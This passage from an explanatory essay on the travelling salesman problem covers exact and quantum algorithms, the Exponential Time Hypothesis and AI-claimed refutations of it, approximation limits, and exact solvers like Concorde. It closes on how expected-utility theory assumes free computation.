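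For networks of one-way roads, the base stayed at 2 until September 2026, when Koana and Kumabe reduced it to 1.9133 in *Breaking the 2^n barrier for directed hamiltonicity* (2026). They build on the fact that finding out whether the number of Hamiltonian cycles is odd or even is easier than finding out whether there are any. An earlier method by Björklund and Thore Husfeldt determines whether the number is odd or even in 1.619^n steps, but this can't distinguish a network with two cycles from one with none. The usual remedy is to give each road a random weight. If the network has any cycles, then with probability at least one half a single cycle is lighter than all the others, so the number of cycles with that total weight is one, which is odd.

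Counting by weight makes the odd-or-even test slower. It takes about (2 − 2^(−d))^n steps if the roads into each stop have at most d different weights. With a separate weight for every road, d could be as large as n − 1, and the base would be close to 2 again. Koana and Kumabe instead delete and duplicate roads at random and sort those entering each stop into three groups, with one weight per group. Each trial takes about 1.875^n steps and may fail, but about (50/49)^n trials are enough, so the total is about 1.9133^n steps. This method doesn't work for the TSP, because real distances are usually all different and the salesman cannot replace them with three random weights.

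Jesper Nederlof's 2020 result allows arbitrary distances, but only in bipartite networks, where the stops form two groups and every road runs from one group to the other. Routing a crane that must alternate between pick-ups and drop-offs is a problem of this kind. His randomised method takes 1.9999^n steps, assuming that computers can multiply two m-by-m tables of numbers in close to m² steps. The school method takes about m³. Researchers call the smallest possible power the matrix multiplication exponent, and his result assumes that it is 2.

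The matrix multiplication exponent may well be 2, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The previous record was 2.371177, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's mathematical releases. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) rewrites the proof in a more general form and shows that its current ingredients cannot give a bound below 9/4. So the new bound does not meet Nederlof's condition, and reaching 2 will take other ideas.

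For bipartite tours, Fang and colleagues gave a method in October 2026 that takes 1.957^n steps, uses no randomness and needs no assumption about matrix multiplication. They assign every stop in one group to a neighbour in the other, and prove that a shortest tour always contains an assignment with the smallest total distance possible for the number of stops each neighbour receives. The assignment cuts the tour into pieces of at most three stops. Held and Karp's table then needs only sets that contain each piece completely or not at all, and they show how to list these sets for all the relevant assignments without too much repetition. The saving is modest, less than a factor of four for 60 stops. The method also works if more than three sevenths of the stops have no roads between them, but that doesn't cover the ordinary TSP, where the salesman can travel directly between any two cities.

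### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Base 2 has lasted so long that the TSP may really need exponential time, but P ≠ NP would not be enough to prove that. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi therefore proposed a stronger conjecture in 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. The constant may be tiny, but a running time such as 2^(n/√(log n)) would violate the hypothesis for every c, because n/√(log n) eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

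Reductions extend the hypothesis to tours, provided they don't enlarge the problem too much. The construction in the previous section turned 100 variables and 400 clauses into 361,800 cities because every variable's row had room for a detour to every clause. But each row only needs room for the clauses that contain its variable. With these shorter rows, m variables and k clauses produce 30k + 6m cities, or 12,600 in the example. If a formula has many clauses, a standard technique called sparsification first replaces it with a collection of formulas that have few clauses per variable, so the number of cities grows only in proportion to the number of variables. A TSP method whose exponent grew more slowly than n would then solve 3-SAT fast enough to contradict the ETH.

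Under the ETH, the TSP takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0, so Held and Karp's method can be improved only by reducing the constant in the exponent. A method that takes 1.1^n steps would still be compatible with the ETH, which doesn't require the base to be 2.

For cities in the plane, the corresponding bound is weaker. Drawing a network in the plane can make its roads cross, and each crossing needs extra stops to keep the two routes apart, so a formula of size s can produce about s² stops. If a method for planar networks had an exponent that grew more slowly than √n, it would solve the original formula with an exponent that grew more slowly than s, which would contradict the ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists this bound both for Hamiltonian cycles in planar networks and for the TSP with straight-line distances in the plane. In three dimensions,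 √n becomes n^(2/3).

### Two claimed refutations

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved the ETH. Each result is an algorithm that counts the truth assignments that satisfy a formula, which also shows whether any exist. Both algorithms take at most 2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, where C is a constant. The factor log log n disappears if the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables.

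*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea of OpenAI's paper with the two clauses "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. If the clauses had no variable in common, we could count the satisfying assignments for each separately and multiply the counts, but they share y. To separate them, we write 1 for true and 0 for false, and score a clause "u or v" as 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v). Multiplying the two clauses' scores for each assignment and adding the products gives 5.

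Now we replace y in the second clause by (1 − T)·y + T·z, where T is a number we can choose. The sum becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 0 it is 5, the count we want. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the formula splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, and the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. If we know this value and that the line has slope −2, we can work back to 5 at T = 0.

A large formula needs a curve of higher degree, so the algorithm has to compute values and rates of change at several choices of T. No choice separates the variables completely, because the groups stay linked through summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group. The algorithm must try every combination of summary values. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries, and using fewer values of T means computing more rates of change, which is slow. OpenAI's proof balances these trade-offs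 so that each group contains a shrinking fraction of all the variables. The sharper bound quoted above comes from an appendix of the same paper, where the method is closer to Anthropic's.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's algorithm treats the formula as a network of tables that share information along their connections. Combining two tables normally requires checking that they agree on all the information they share. The algorithm rewrites these checks as a sum of simpler terms, some with a minus sign, each of which it can evaluate quickly in its own order. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each further level of recursion squares the number of tables the method can handle, which doubles the logarithm of that number, and divides the exponent per unit of shared information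 by √2. After ten levels, the logarithm has grown by a factor of 1,024 and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 32, the square root of 1,024. This is why the running time contains the square root of the logarithm.

Logarithms grow so slowly that neither algorithm is practical, and according to Majdoddin both papers say so. OpenAI gives no value for C. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound would beat trying all 2^n assignments only above about 10^32 variables if C were 2, and above 10^126 if C were 3. They then work out the constants from the proof in the appendix. When the number of clauses per variable is limited, the proof guarantees a faster running time than brute force only once the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

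Majdoddin compares the algorithms with the best known ones rather than with brute force. For formulas with one clause per variable, he calculates that Anthropic's bound is better only above about 2^33858 clauses, and he lowers this threshold to 2^420, or roughly 10^126, by modifying the algorithm. For general 3-SAT, his reduced estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He wrote the paper with Anthropic's models, and the figures for general 3-SAT are unproved estimates. But the figures would have to be enormously wrong for a computer to handle formulas of any of these sizes.

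Both companies published their refutations in ordinary language and in Lean, NDTV reported. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review of the proofs' correctness, together with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis publicly. In an AFP interview published by The Standard, Williams said he felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. Brunner and colleagues treat the ETH as false, but Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still included the condition "If the reported bounds hold" in November.

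Even if the new results hold, the lower bounds for the TSP weaken only slightly. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is weaker than the ETH. Brunner and colleagues prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n. With the shorter reduction above, the hypothesis rules out a TSP method that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps, but not one that takes 2^(n/√(log n)). For cities in the plane, it rules out a method that takes 2^(n^0.49) steps. The hypothesis is also unproved, and a refutation of the ETH would be some reason to trust it less.

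### Why no faster TSP method follows

The new algorithms don't necessarily speed up the TSP. By Cook's theorem, a computer can translate the budget question into a formula, but the formula needs more variables than there are cities.

A formula can describe a tour by recording which city comes at each of the n positions. Each city's number takes about log n binary digits, so the formula needs about n·log n variables, plus more to add up the distances. Even the better of the two bounds, the one for formulas with few clauses, then has an exponent of about n·log n/√(log n), or n·√(log n), which is larger than the n in Held and Karp's 2^n. With the constant C set to 1, a thousand cities give about 10,000 variables and an exponent of about 3,300 instead of 1,000. For a million cities, the exponent is nearly five times the number of cities. The ratio keeps growing, so a better constant would help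 only up to some number of cities.

A cleverer way of writing down the tour doesn't avoid this. A formula needs at least log₂((n−1)!/2) variables to tell all (n−1)!/2 tours apart, and that number also grows like n·log n. If each city has only a few roads, recording which roads the tour uses takes fewer variables, but the formula must then also ensure that these roads form one tour and not several separate loops. A common way to do this is to number the cities in the order they are visited, which again takes about n·log n variables. Molter describes a similar obstacle for a puzzle in which one picks a point from each of k rows of k points so that all the chosen points are linked to one another.

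These arguments concern only translations into 3-SAT. Someone might still apply the new techniques directly to tours, and without the ETH there is less reason to think this must fail.

### Could a physical device find the tour at once?

The running times so far assume an ordinary computer, but quantum computers can do some searches faster. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can find a marked item among N candidates after about √N tests. His method puts all the candidates into superposition, a combined quantum state, and then gradually increases the probability that a measurement returns the right one. A variant finds the shortest of N tours equally fast. Charles Bennett and colleagues had already proved that a quantum computer that can only test candidates cannot do fundamentally better.

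A quantum computer can search an unorganised list in roughly the square root of the number of steps needed to check every item, but this is not much help when the list contains every tour. Sixty cities have about 7×10^79 tours, so the search would take about 8×10^39 steps. Held and Karp's method takes about 4×10^21 steps on an ordinary computer because it uses the structure of the problem.

Andris Ambainis and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2019. In a simple version, an ordinary computer first fills in the table for all sets of up to a quarter of the cities, which takes about 1.755^n steps. A quantum search then looks for the best way to divide the cities into halves and each half into quarters, reading the routes for the quarters from the table. There are about 2^n ways to choose the first half and 2^(n/2) ways to divide each half again, so the search takes about 2^(n/2) × 2^(n/4)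 steps, or 1.682^n. By balancing the two stages better, they reduced the total to 1.7274^n.

This remained the record until November 2026, when Miyamoto reduced it to 1.70961^n. He cuts the tour into four paths of different lengths and applies the colouring trick described above to the longest one. The table for that path then covers only some of its possible sets, and the quantum search makes up for the low chance that a colouring preserves the shortest tour. For 60 cities, 1.70961^n is about 12,000 times smaller than 2^n. In the same number of steps, the quantum method could handle about 29 per cent more cities than a method that takes 2^n steps.

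The comparison also favours the quantum computer because Miyamoto assumes it can read any entry of a huge table in one step, even while it is in a superposition of addresses. For 60 cities, ignoring smaller factors, the table would have about 9×10^13 entries and the computer would need another 12 billion words of writable quantum memory, which is far beyond anything anyone has built.

People have also suggested leaving the computation to nature. Scott Aaronson examined many such ideas in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). One of them uses two glass plates with pegs between them. When the plates are dipped into soapy water and pulled out, a film connects the pegs, and surface tension shortens it. The shortest possible network may have junctions between the pegs, and finding it is NP-hard, unlike finding the shortest spanning tree. If the film always reached that network quickly,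 people could find tours by converting travelling salesman problems into arrangements of pegs. Aaronson tried the experiment and found that the film sometimes stopped at a network that was not the shortest. The film stops contracting when no small change would make it shorter, even if a very different network would be.

Other proposals would save time but need more of some other resource. An analogue device could encode exponentially many possibilities in a single voltage or length, but someone would have to measure it with exponential precision. A traveller could leave a computer running on Earth, fly at almost the speed of light and return after the computer has finished, having aged only a little. But to skip an exponentially long computation, the spacecraft would need exponentially much energy. A computer that could send its results back in time might solve NP-complete problems quickly,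 if the laws of physics allow it. Aaronson did not expect any of these proposals to work. He suggested that physicists might one day treat the impossibility of solving NP-complete problems efficiently as a principle, like the impossibility of sending signals faster than light.

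## Near-optimal tours and large instances solved exactly

A salesman who accepts a tour slightly longer than the shortest can often find one quickly. How close he is guaranteed to get depends on the distances. If they are arbitrary, no fast method can guarantee how close its tour will be to the shortest unless P equals NP. If a detour is never shorter than the direct connection, a method from the 1970s always finds a tour at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. If the distances are straight lines on a map, he can get as close as he likes.

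A method's approximation ratio is the guaranteed upper limit on the ratio of its tour's length to the shortest possible length. In the five-city example, always going to the nearest city gave a tour of 23, while the shortest is 19, so that rule's approximation ratio is at least 23/19, or about 1.21. It may be much higher, because the guarantee has to cover every instance.

### Arbitrary distances

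In 1976 Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method has a fixed approximation ratio for arbitrary distances. Suppose someone had a fast method with a ratio of 10. We take the network of 78 stops from the proof of NP-hardness and again put two cities at distance 1 if a road joins them, but now at distance 781 otherwise. If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the shortest tour has length 78, so the method must return a tour of at most 780, which cannot include a connection of length 781. If there is no Hamiltonian cycle, every tour includes such a connection and is at least 77 + 781 = 858 long. We could therefore tell from the length of the method's tour whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is an NP-complete question.

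Replacing 781 with a larger number rules out any other ratio. The ratio can even double with every added city, because writing the longer distance then takes only about one more binary digit per city. *TSP with Predictions* (2026) shows that the result still holds if the method also receives predictions about the shortest tour, even when their error is arbitrarily small.

The proof requires two cities that are 781 apart, even though a route between them through a third city may have length 2. Ordinary travel distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which means no detour is shorter than the direct connection. The five-city example satisfies it too.

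### Within 50 per cent

Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a method for such distances in the 1970s. It begins with the shortest spanning tree, which in the example consists of AB, BC, CE and BD and has length 12. The salesman cannot walk along each connection of a tree once and return to his start, because every city would need an even number of connections for him to leave it as often as he arrives. C has two, but A, D and E have one each and B has three.

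The method therefore joins the odd cities in pairs, keeping the total distance within pairs as short as possible. The number of odd cities is always even, since each connection has two ends. Pairing A with B and D with E gives a distance of 11, A with D and B with E gives 12, and A with E and B with D gives 8. Adding the shortest pairing to the tree brings the total length to 20, with BD included twice. The salesman can walk A-B-D-B-C-E-A, but he saves 1 by skipping the second visit to B and going directly from D to C. This gives the shortest tour, A-B-D-C-E-A, with length 19. Finding it was partly luck, because skipping the first visit to B instead would have given a tour of length 20.

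Twenty cities that each have an odd number of connections can be paired in 654,729,075 ways, but a computer can find the pairing with the shortest total distance in polynomial time without listing them all, so the whole method takes polynomial time.

The method's tour is never more than one and a half times as long as the shortest. Removing one connection from the shortest tour leaves a spanning tree, so the shortest spanning tree is no longer than the shortest tour. To bound the length of the pairing, we follow the shortest tour but skip the cities that are not odd. By the triangle inequality, this round trip is no longer than the tour. In the example it is A-B-D-E-A, with length 2 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 19. Taking every other connection gives two pairings, AB with DE (11) and BD with EA (8). The shorter of the two is at most half as long as the round trip, and the method's pairing is no longer than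 that. The tree and the pairing together are therefore at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest tour, and skipping repeated visits adds no length.

Skipping the pairing and walking along every connection of the tree in both directions gives a ratio of 2. A million cities have about 500 billion distances between them, so even reading them all is a lot of work. *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* (Azarmehr and Behnezhad, 2026) proves that a computer can estimate the length of the shortest tour with a ratio slightly below 2 while reading only a fraction of the distances, and that this fraction shrinks toward zero as the number of cities grows. The estimate is correct with a probability of at least two thirds, but the method does not produce a tour.

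### Tours made of fractions

The spanning tree also gives a lower bound of 12 on the length of the shortest tour, which is weak because the shortest tour has length 19. Improved approximation methods and exact solvers both get a stronger bound from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every tour but also some solutions that are not tours.

In this relaxation, the salesman may use a fraction of a connection, or use it more than once. Each connection gets a non-negative number, and the numbers on each city's connections must add up to 2. The task is to minimise the total distance, where half a connection counts for half its distance. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly even with millions of variables. An ordinary tour meets these conditions because it gives 1 to the connections it uses and 0 to the rest, so the relaxation's minimum cannot be longer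 than the shortest tour.

For the five cities, the minimum is 18. The solution uses AB, BD and AD once each and CE twice, so it is a triangle and a separate trip from C to E and back. Every tour has at least two connections leading out of the group of C and E, so we can exclude this solution by adding that requirement as a condition. Such a condition is called a cutting plane, because it cuts off a false solution without cutting off any tour. The minimum is now 19, which proves that the known tour is the shortest. The optimality certificate for this example was a solution of the same linear program in its other form, called the dual. Its correction of 1 for CE comes from the new condition.

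There is one such condition for every group of cities, and 20 cities can be split into two groups in more than half a million ways. The computer does not have to list them all, because given a solution, it can find a violated condition in polynomial time if there is one, add it, and solve the program again. Researchers call the program with all the group conditions the subtour relaxation.

The relaxation's minimum can still be too low. Suppose a river has three towns on each bank, and a bridge joins each town to the one opposite. The distance is 1 across a bridge, 2 between towns on the same bank, and 3 between towns that are diagonally opposite. The shortest tour has length 10 and runs along one bank, over a bridge, back along the other bank and over another bridge. The relaxation reaches 9 by using all three bridges once and half of every connection between towns on the same bank. No tour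 can do this, because a tour crosses the river an even number of times.

If the bridges are long roads with many stops, the relaxation still covers each road once, for a total of about three road lengths. A tour has to cover one of the roads twice, for a total of about four, so the ratio of the shortest tour to the relaxation approaches 4/3. The conjecture that this ratio can never be worse than 4/3 is one of the best-known open problems about the TSP. *Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP* (Cook, Hougardy and Petrich, 2026) computes the worst ratio exactly for small numbers of cities.

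### The limits from both sides

Christofides and Serdyukov's ratio of 3/2 remained the best known for more than forty years. In 2021 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan proved that a slightly different method does better. It solves the subtour relaxation, then picks a random spanning tree in which each connection appears with a probability equal to its fraction in that solution, and which is otherwise as random as possible. On average, the tree is as long as the relaxation's minimum, and pairing its odd cities adds slightly less than half that length.

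They proved a ratio of 3/2 − 10^−36. Leonid Gurvits, Klein and Jonathan Leake later improved this to about 3/2 − 10^−34, according to Klein and Taziki's *Dual Charging for Half-Integral TSP* (2025). If the shortest tour were as long as the Equator, the new ratio would reduce the maximum length guaranteed by the old 3/2 by less than a billionth of the width of a proton. *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, claims an improvement on 3/2 of about 2 × 10^−30 for the same method.

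The method is probably much better than these figures suggest. The worst known instances for it give a ratio of 11/8, or 1.375. In *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*, Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026) prove a ratio of at most 10/7 (about 1.43) for a class of instances that includes them. Klein and Taziki prove a ratio of at most 1.49776 whenever the relaxation's solution uses only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, as it does in the river example. Some researchers conjecture that the gap between the relaxation and the shortest tour is largest in such instances.

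Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, prove that guaranteeing any ratio below 111/110 is NP-hard. They start from a theorem of Johan Håstad about equations such as "x + y + z is even", where each variable is 0 or 1. He proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of equations that can almost all hold at once from sets in which hardly more than half can. The reduction turns each equation into a gadget, a small piece of network that adds distance to the tour if the equation fails. The shortest tours for the second type of set are then longer than those for the first by a factor of about 111/110, so a fast method that guaranteed a smaller ratio could tell the two types apart.

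The strength of the result depends on how much a failed equation lengthens the tour, relative to the tour's total length. Researchers had gradually raised the factor from 5381/5380 to 117/116 by designing better gadgets. Nagda and colleagues searched for a better gadget with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that produces gadgets and another program scores the results. One gadget it found has only 12 stops and 20 roads, but checking it requires going through roughly 40 million constraints, which took their verifier about a second.

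Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a tour within 0.9 per cent of the shortest. The best guarantee proved so far is slightly under 50 per cent. The table adds the limits for some other kinds of distances. *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng, 2026) proves the hardness figure for the case where every distance is 1 or 2.

| Distances | Best proven ratio of a fast method | NP-hard to guarantee less than |
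|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary** | none | any fixed ratio |
| **Triangle inequality** | about 1.5 − 10^−34 | 111/110 (1.009) |
| **Only 1 and 2** | 8/7 (1.143) | 2639/2634 (1.002) |
| **Straight lines in the plane** | any ratio above 1 | no such limit |

Guarantees between these cases are also possible. For example, if the longest distance is at most 1.5 times the shortest, any tour has a ratio of at most 1.5, and the method of Liu and colleagues lowers this bound to about 1.29.

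Another special case is graphic TSP, where the distance between two cities is the number of roads on the shortest path between them. A method can start with more roads than a tree needs and then remove some. Removing a road changes an odd number of connections at each end to an even one, just as adding a road does, but it makes the tour shorter. The difficulty is keeping the network connected. Tobias Mömke and Ola Svensson arranged some of the roads in pairs so that removing one road from each pair never disconnects the network. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) uses larger groups of roads that meet at one city, and can remove all but one road from each group. This preprint lowers the ratio from 7/5, the record for fourteen years, to 89/64, or about 1.391.

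### Cities in the plane

Sanjeev Arora (1998) and Joseph Mitchell (1999) independently showed that, for straight-line distances in the plane, polynomial-time algorithms can find a tour within any fixed percentage above zero of the shortest length. For example, the tour can be guaranteed to be at most 1 per cent longer than the shortest, or at most 0.1 per cent longer.

Arora's method divides the map into squares, divides those into smaller squares, and so on. The tour may cross the border of a square only a few times, and only at a few evenly spaced gates. The computer finds the best route for every way of entering and leaving each of the smallest squares, then combines these into routes for larger and larger squares until it has a tour of the whole map. Going through the gates makes the tour longer than necessary, but if the grid is positioned at random, the extra length is small on average,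 and more gates make it smaller.

More gates also mean more combinations. For any fixed percentage, the running time is polynomial in the number of cities, but it rises steeply as the percentage falls. The method therefore does not give a fast way to find the exact shortest tour, a problem that is NP-hard in the plane too.

### How exact solvers close the gap

Exact solvers such as Concorde, written by David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook, look for a good tour, usually by improving an existing one a few connections at a time. They also solve the relaxation and keep raising its minimum, which is a lower bound on the length of any tour. When the lower bound equals the length of the best tour found, the solver has its optimality certificate. If all distances are whole numbers, it can stop as soon as the lower bound is less than 1 below that length.

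In the river example, the group conditions leave the bound at 9, so the solver needs a different kind of cutting plane, such as a comb inequality. We draw one border around the north bank (the handle of the comb) and one around each pair of towns joined by a bridge (its three teeth), then add up the number of times a tour crosses each border. Each of the four counts is even and at least 2, because a tour that leaves a group has to come back. Their sum is therefore 8 or at least 10. If it were 8, the tour would cross every border exactly twice. But a tour that crosses a tooth's border only twice must use the bridge inside, so this tour would use all three bridges and cross the river more than twice, which is a contradiction. The sum is therefore at least 10 for every tour, while for the relaxation's solution it is only 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9.

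In this example, the distance between any two towns happens to equal the number of borders between them, so the counts add up to the length of the tour. The new condition raises the bound directly to 10.

Martin Grötschel and Manfred Padberg introduced comb inequalities in their general form in 1979 and conjectured that a polynomial-time method can find a violated one whenever one exists. The preprint *Separating comb inequalities is NP-hard* (Finet and Drouin-Touchette, 2026) proves that this is false unless P equals NP. The proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a fractional solution of the relaxation that violates some comb inequality exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a solution for 32,030 cities. Solving the TSP by adding cutting planes can therefore involve NP-hard subproblems.

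Solvers search for combs with quick rules that may miss some. Missing a comb can slow the solver but cannot make the result wrong, because every condition the solver adds is true of all tours. Finet and Drouin-Touchette cite a test on 15 instances of 1,000 to 2,500 cities in which switching off two of Concorde's comb-finding routines more than doubled the running time.

If the solver finds no more useful cutting planes, it branches. It picks a connection with a fractional value and solves the relaxation twice, once with the connection required and once with it forbidden. Every tour belongs to one of these two cases. In the river example, branching on any connection along a bank gives a minimum of 10 in both cases, even without the comb. In larger instances, the solver adds more cutting planes in each case and may have to branch again. It can drop a case once its lower bound reaches the length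 of the best known tour. Each round of branching can double the number of cases, so the worst-case time is still exponential.

### Tens of thousands of cities

The tour of 24,978 places in Sweden shows how much stronger a lower bound for one instance can be than a general guarantee. Three months after Helsgaun found the tour, researchers could prove that it was at most 1.00008 times as long as the shortest. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a tour at most 1.009 times as long as the shortest for every instance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Eurasia Review recommends that buyers of routing software ask for the lower bound along with the tour, so that they know how much a better route could still save.

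In 2006, Applegate, Bixby, Chvátal, Cook and colleagues solved an instance of 85,900 cities from the layout of a computer chip, using about 136 years of processor time. In 2009 they published a program and data that let other people check the proof that the tour is optimal. Checking all the cases of such a proof works on the same principle as comparing ten distances with five numbers, but takes far more work.

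Cook, Daniel Espinoza, Marcos Goycoolea and Helsgaun announced in 2025 that they had found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The walk takes about 178 days. This instance has slightly fewer stops than the chip, but the distances between its more than 3.3 billion pairs of bars are walking times along real roads.

### Is the problem easy in practice?

These records seem to support the objection that the TSP is hard only in theory, and for many users that objection is right. A delivery firm with a few hundred stops can usually get a shortest tour from a solver, and where that takes too long, a tour within a fraction of a per cent of the shortest length is normally good enough.

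The records do not, however, limit how long other instances can take. A program could store Helsgaun's tour, which fits into 47 kilobytes, and print it at once, but it could not solve even a slightly different map. If one distance fell by ten units, the stored tour would be at most ten units too long, but finding out whether it was still the shortest would require new computation.

The number of cities is also a poor guide to difficulty. In *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2021), Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong constructed sets of points in the plane for which the ratio of the shortest tour to the subtour relaxation approaches 4/3, as it does for the river with long roads. Concorde needed several days to solve one of these instances with only 200 cities, more than a million times as long as for a standard test instance of similar size. A solver needs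 many cutting planes and a lot of branching to close a wide gap between the relaxation and the shortest tour.

Randomly placed cities are much easier, but the running time still grows quickly. Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle, in *On the Empirical Scaling of Run-Time for Finding Optimal Solutions to the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2014), timed Concorde on cities placed at random in a square. The typical running time grew roughly as an exponential of √n, the same form as the worst-case lower bound that the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies for cities in the plane.

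Hard instances can also come from other problems through reductions. One example is factoring a number of several hundred digits, which a logical formula can express as the multiplication of two unknown numbers. The construction in the NP-hardness proof turns this formula into cities and distances, and anyone who found the shortest tour could read off the two factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find such factors on an ordinary computer, and widely used encryption relies on that, so a solver that was fast on every instance would break this encryption.

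## The ideal decider, for whom computation is free

An ideal decider would know the factors of a number with several hundred digits as soon as it knew the distances in the corresponding travelling salesman instance. This ability is an unintended consequence of standard decision theory, which consists of a rule for choosing between options and a few axioms about probability.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the perfectly rational agent of economics has complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to work out which option is best. A salesman with a table of distances has the information, and he can foresee the length of any tour by adding up its distances. He lacks only the means to find the best tour, so his case isolates the theory's assumption about computation.

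### The rule of expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option a is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) · u(x)

Here x runs through the possible outcomes, p(x | a) is the probability of x if the agent takes option a, and u(x) is the utility of x. For someone who values every euro equally, a bet with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20 has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, so it is better than not betting.

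In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the rule fits everyone whose preferences between gambles meet three conditions. First, the preferences must rank all gambles in a single order, with ties allowed. Second, if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R must be exactly as good as Q. Third, mixing P and Q with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, must not change which of them is better. The theorem assumes this complete ranking and does not explain how anyone arrives at it.

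For the five cities, let the utility of a tour be minus its length. Each tour has one certain outcome, so the expected-utility sum has a single term. The tour A-B-D-C-E-A has an expected utility of −19, the tour that starts at A and always goes to the nearest unvisited city has −23, and the worst tour has −29. The rule therefore selects A-B-D-C-E-A. Any other utility that falls as length grows would give the same result, because the outcomes are certain.

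The rule is to compare twelve numbers, but it does not include a way to calculate them or to avoid listing them all. With 60 cities, the formula is the same, but there are about 7×10^79 numbers to compare.

### Choosing "the shortest tour, whichever it is"

Suppose the salesman has only had time to try the nearest-city rule from A, which gave him a tour of length 23. He also knows from the sum of the distances that the mean length of all twelve tours is 24. If he picked one of the other eleven tours at random, its expected length would be 265/11, or about 24.1, so he should drive the tour he has. But if "drive the shortest tour, whichever it is" counts as another option, he should choose that instead, because the shortest tour is certainly no longer than 23, even though he still wouldn't know which city to drive to first from A.

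In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) examines what should count as an option. Someone finds a blueberry shrub but thinks its berries may be poisonous tutsan berries. If we describe one of her options as "eat a blueberry", its expected utility leaves out the poison, because blueberries aren't poisonous. The rule of maximising expected utility could then favour eating a berry even if she were almost sure it was a tutsan berry.

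One way to exclude such descriptions is to require that an option be something the agent could become certain of merely by deciding on it. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent knows that one of two berries is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can eat the blueberry in the sense that one of the decisions open to her would lead to it. But no decision would make her certain that she was eating it, so "eat the blueberry" is not an option. Similarly, the salesman can drive any of the twelve tours, but deciding to drive the shortest does not give him a route. Schwarz's *Ability and Possibility* has a similar example, in which Maisy does not know the combination to a safe. It seems wrong to say that she can open the safe, even if she could physically dial any combination.

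Schwarz himself thinks that the condition demands too much certainty. A person who decides to raise an arm cannot rule out that the muscles have just stopped working, and the salesman's van might break down on any tour. But a weaker condition, which requires only near certainty, is enough here. If the salesman decides on A-B-D-C-E-A, he can be nearly certain that he will drive it, whereas deciding on "the shortest tour" leaves him as unsure of his route as before. He can choose to spend an hour running a program and then drive the best tour it has found, but he cannot be sure of the result.

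Unlike the berry picker, the salesman lacks no fact about the world, which makes his case more awkward for the theory. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its standard forms in 1954, treated an option as a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The salesman knows all the distances, so only one state is possible. In that state, "drive A-B-D-C-E-A" and "drive the shortest tour" lead to the same tour of length 19, so they are the same function and the theory cannot treat them as different options. They are the same for an ideal decider, which knows which tour is shortest, but a theory for bounded agents, who may not know this, has to distinguish them.

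### How the axioms produce omniscience

The ideal decider owes its knowledge of the shortest tour to the axioms of probability. They give every logical truth probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and the probabilities of statements that exclude one another add up. Let D be the statement that the ten distances are those in the table, and S the statement that no tour of the five cities is shorter than 19. S follows from D, so "D and not S" is a contradiction. Therefore

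p(D) = p(D and S) + p(D and not S) = p(D and S) ≤ p(S)

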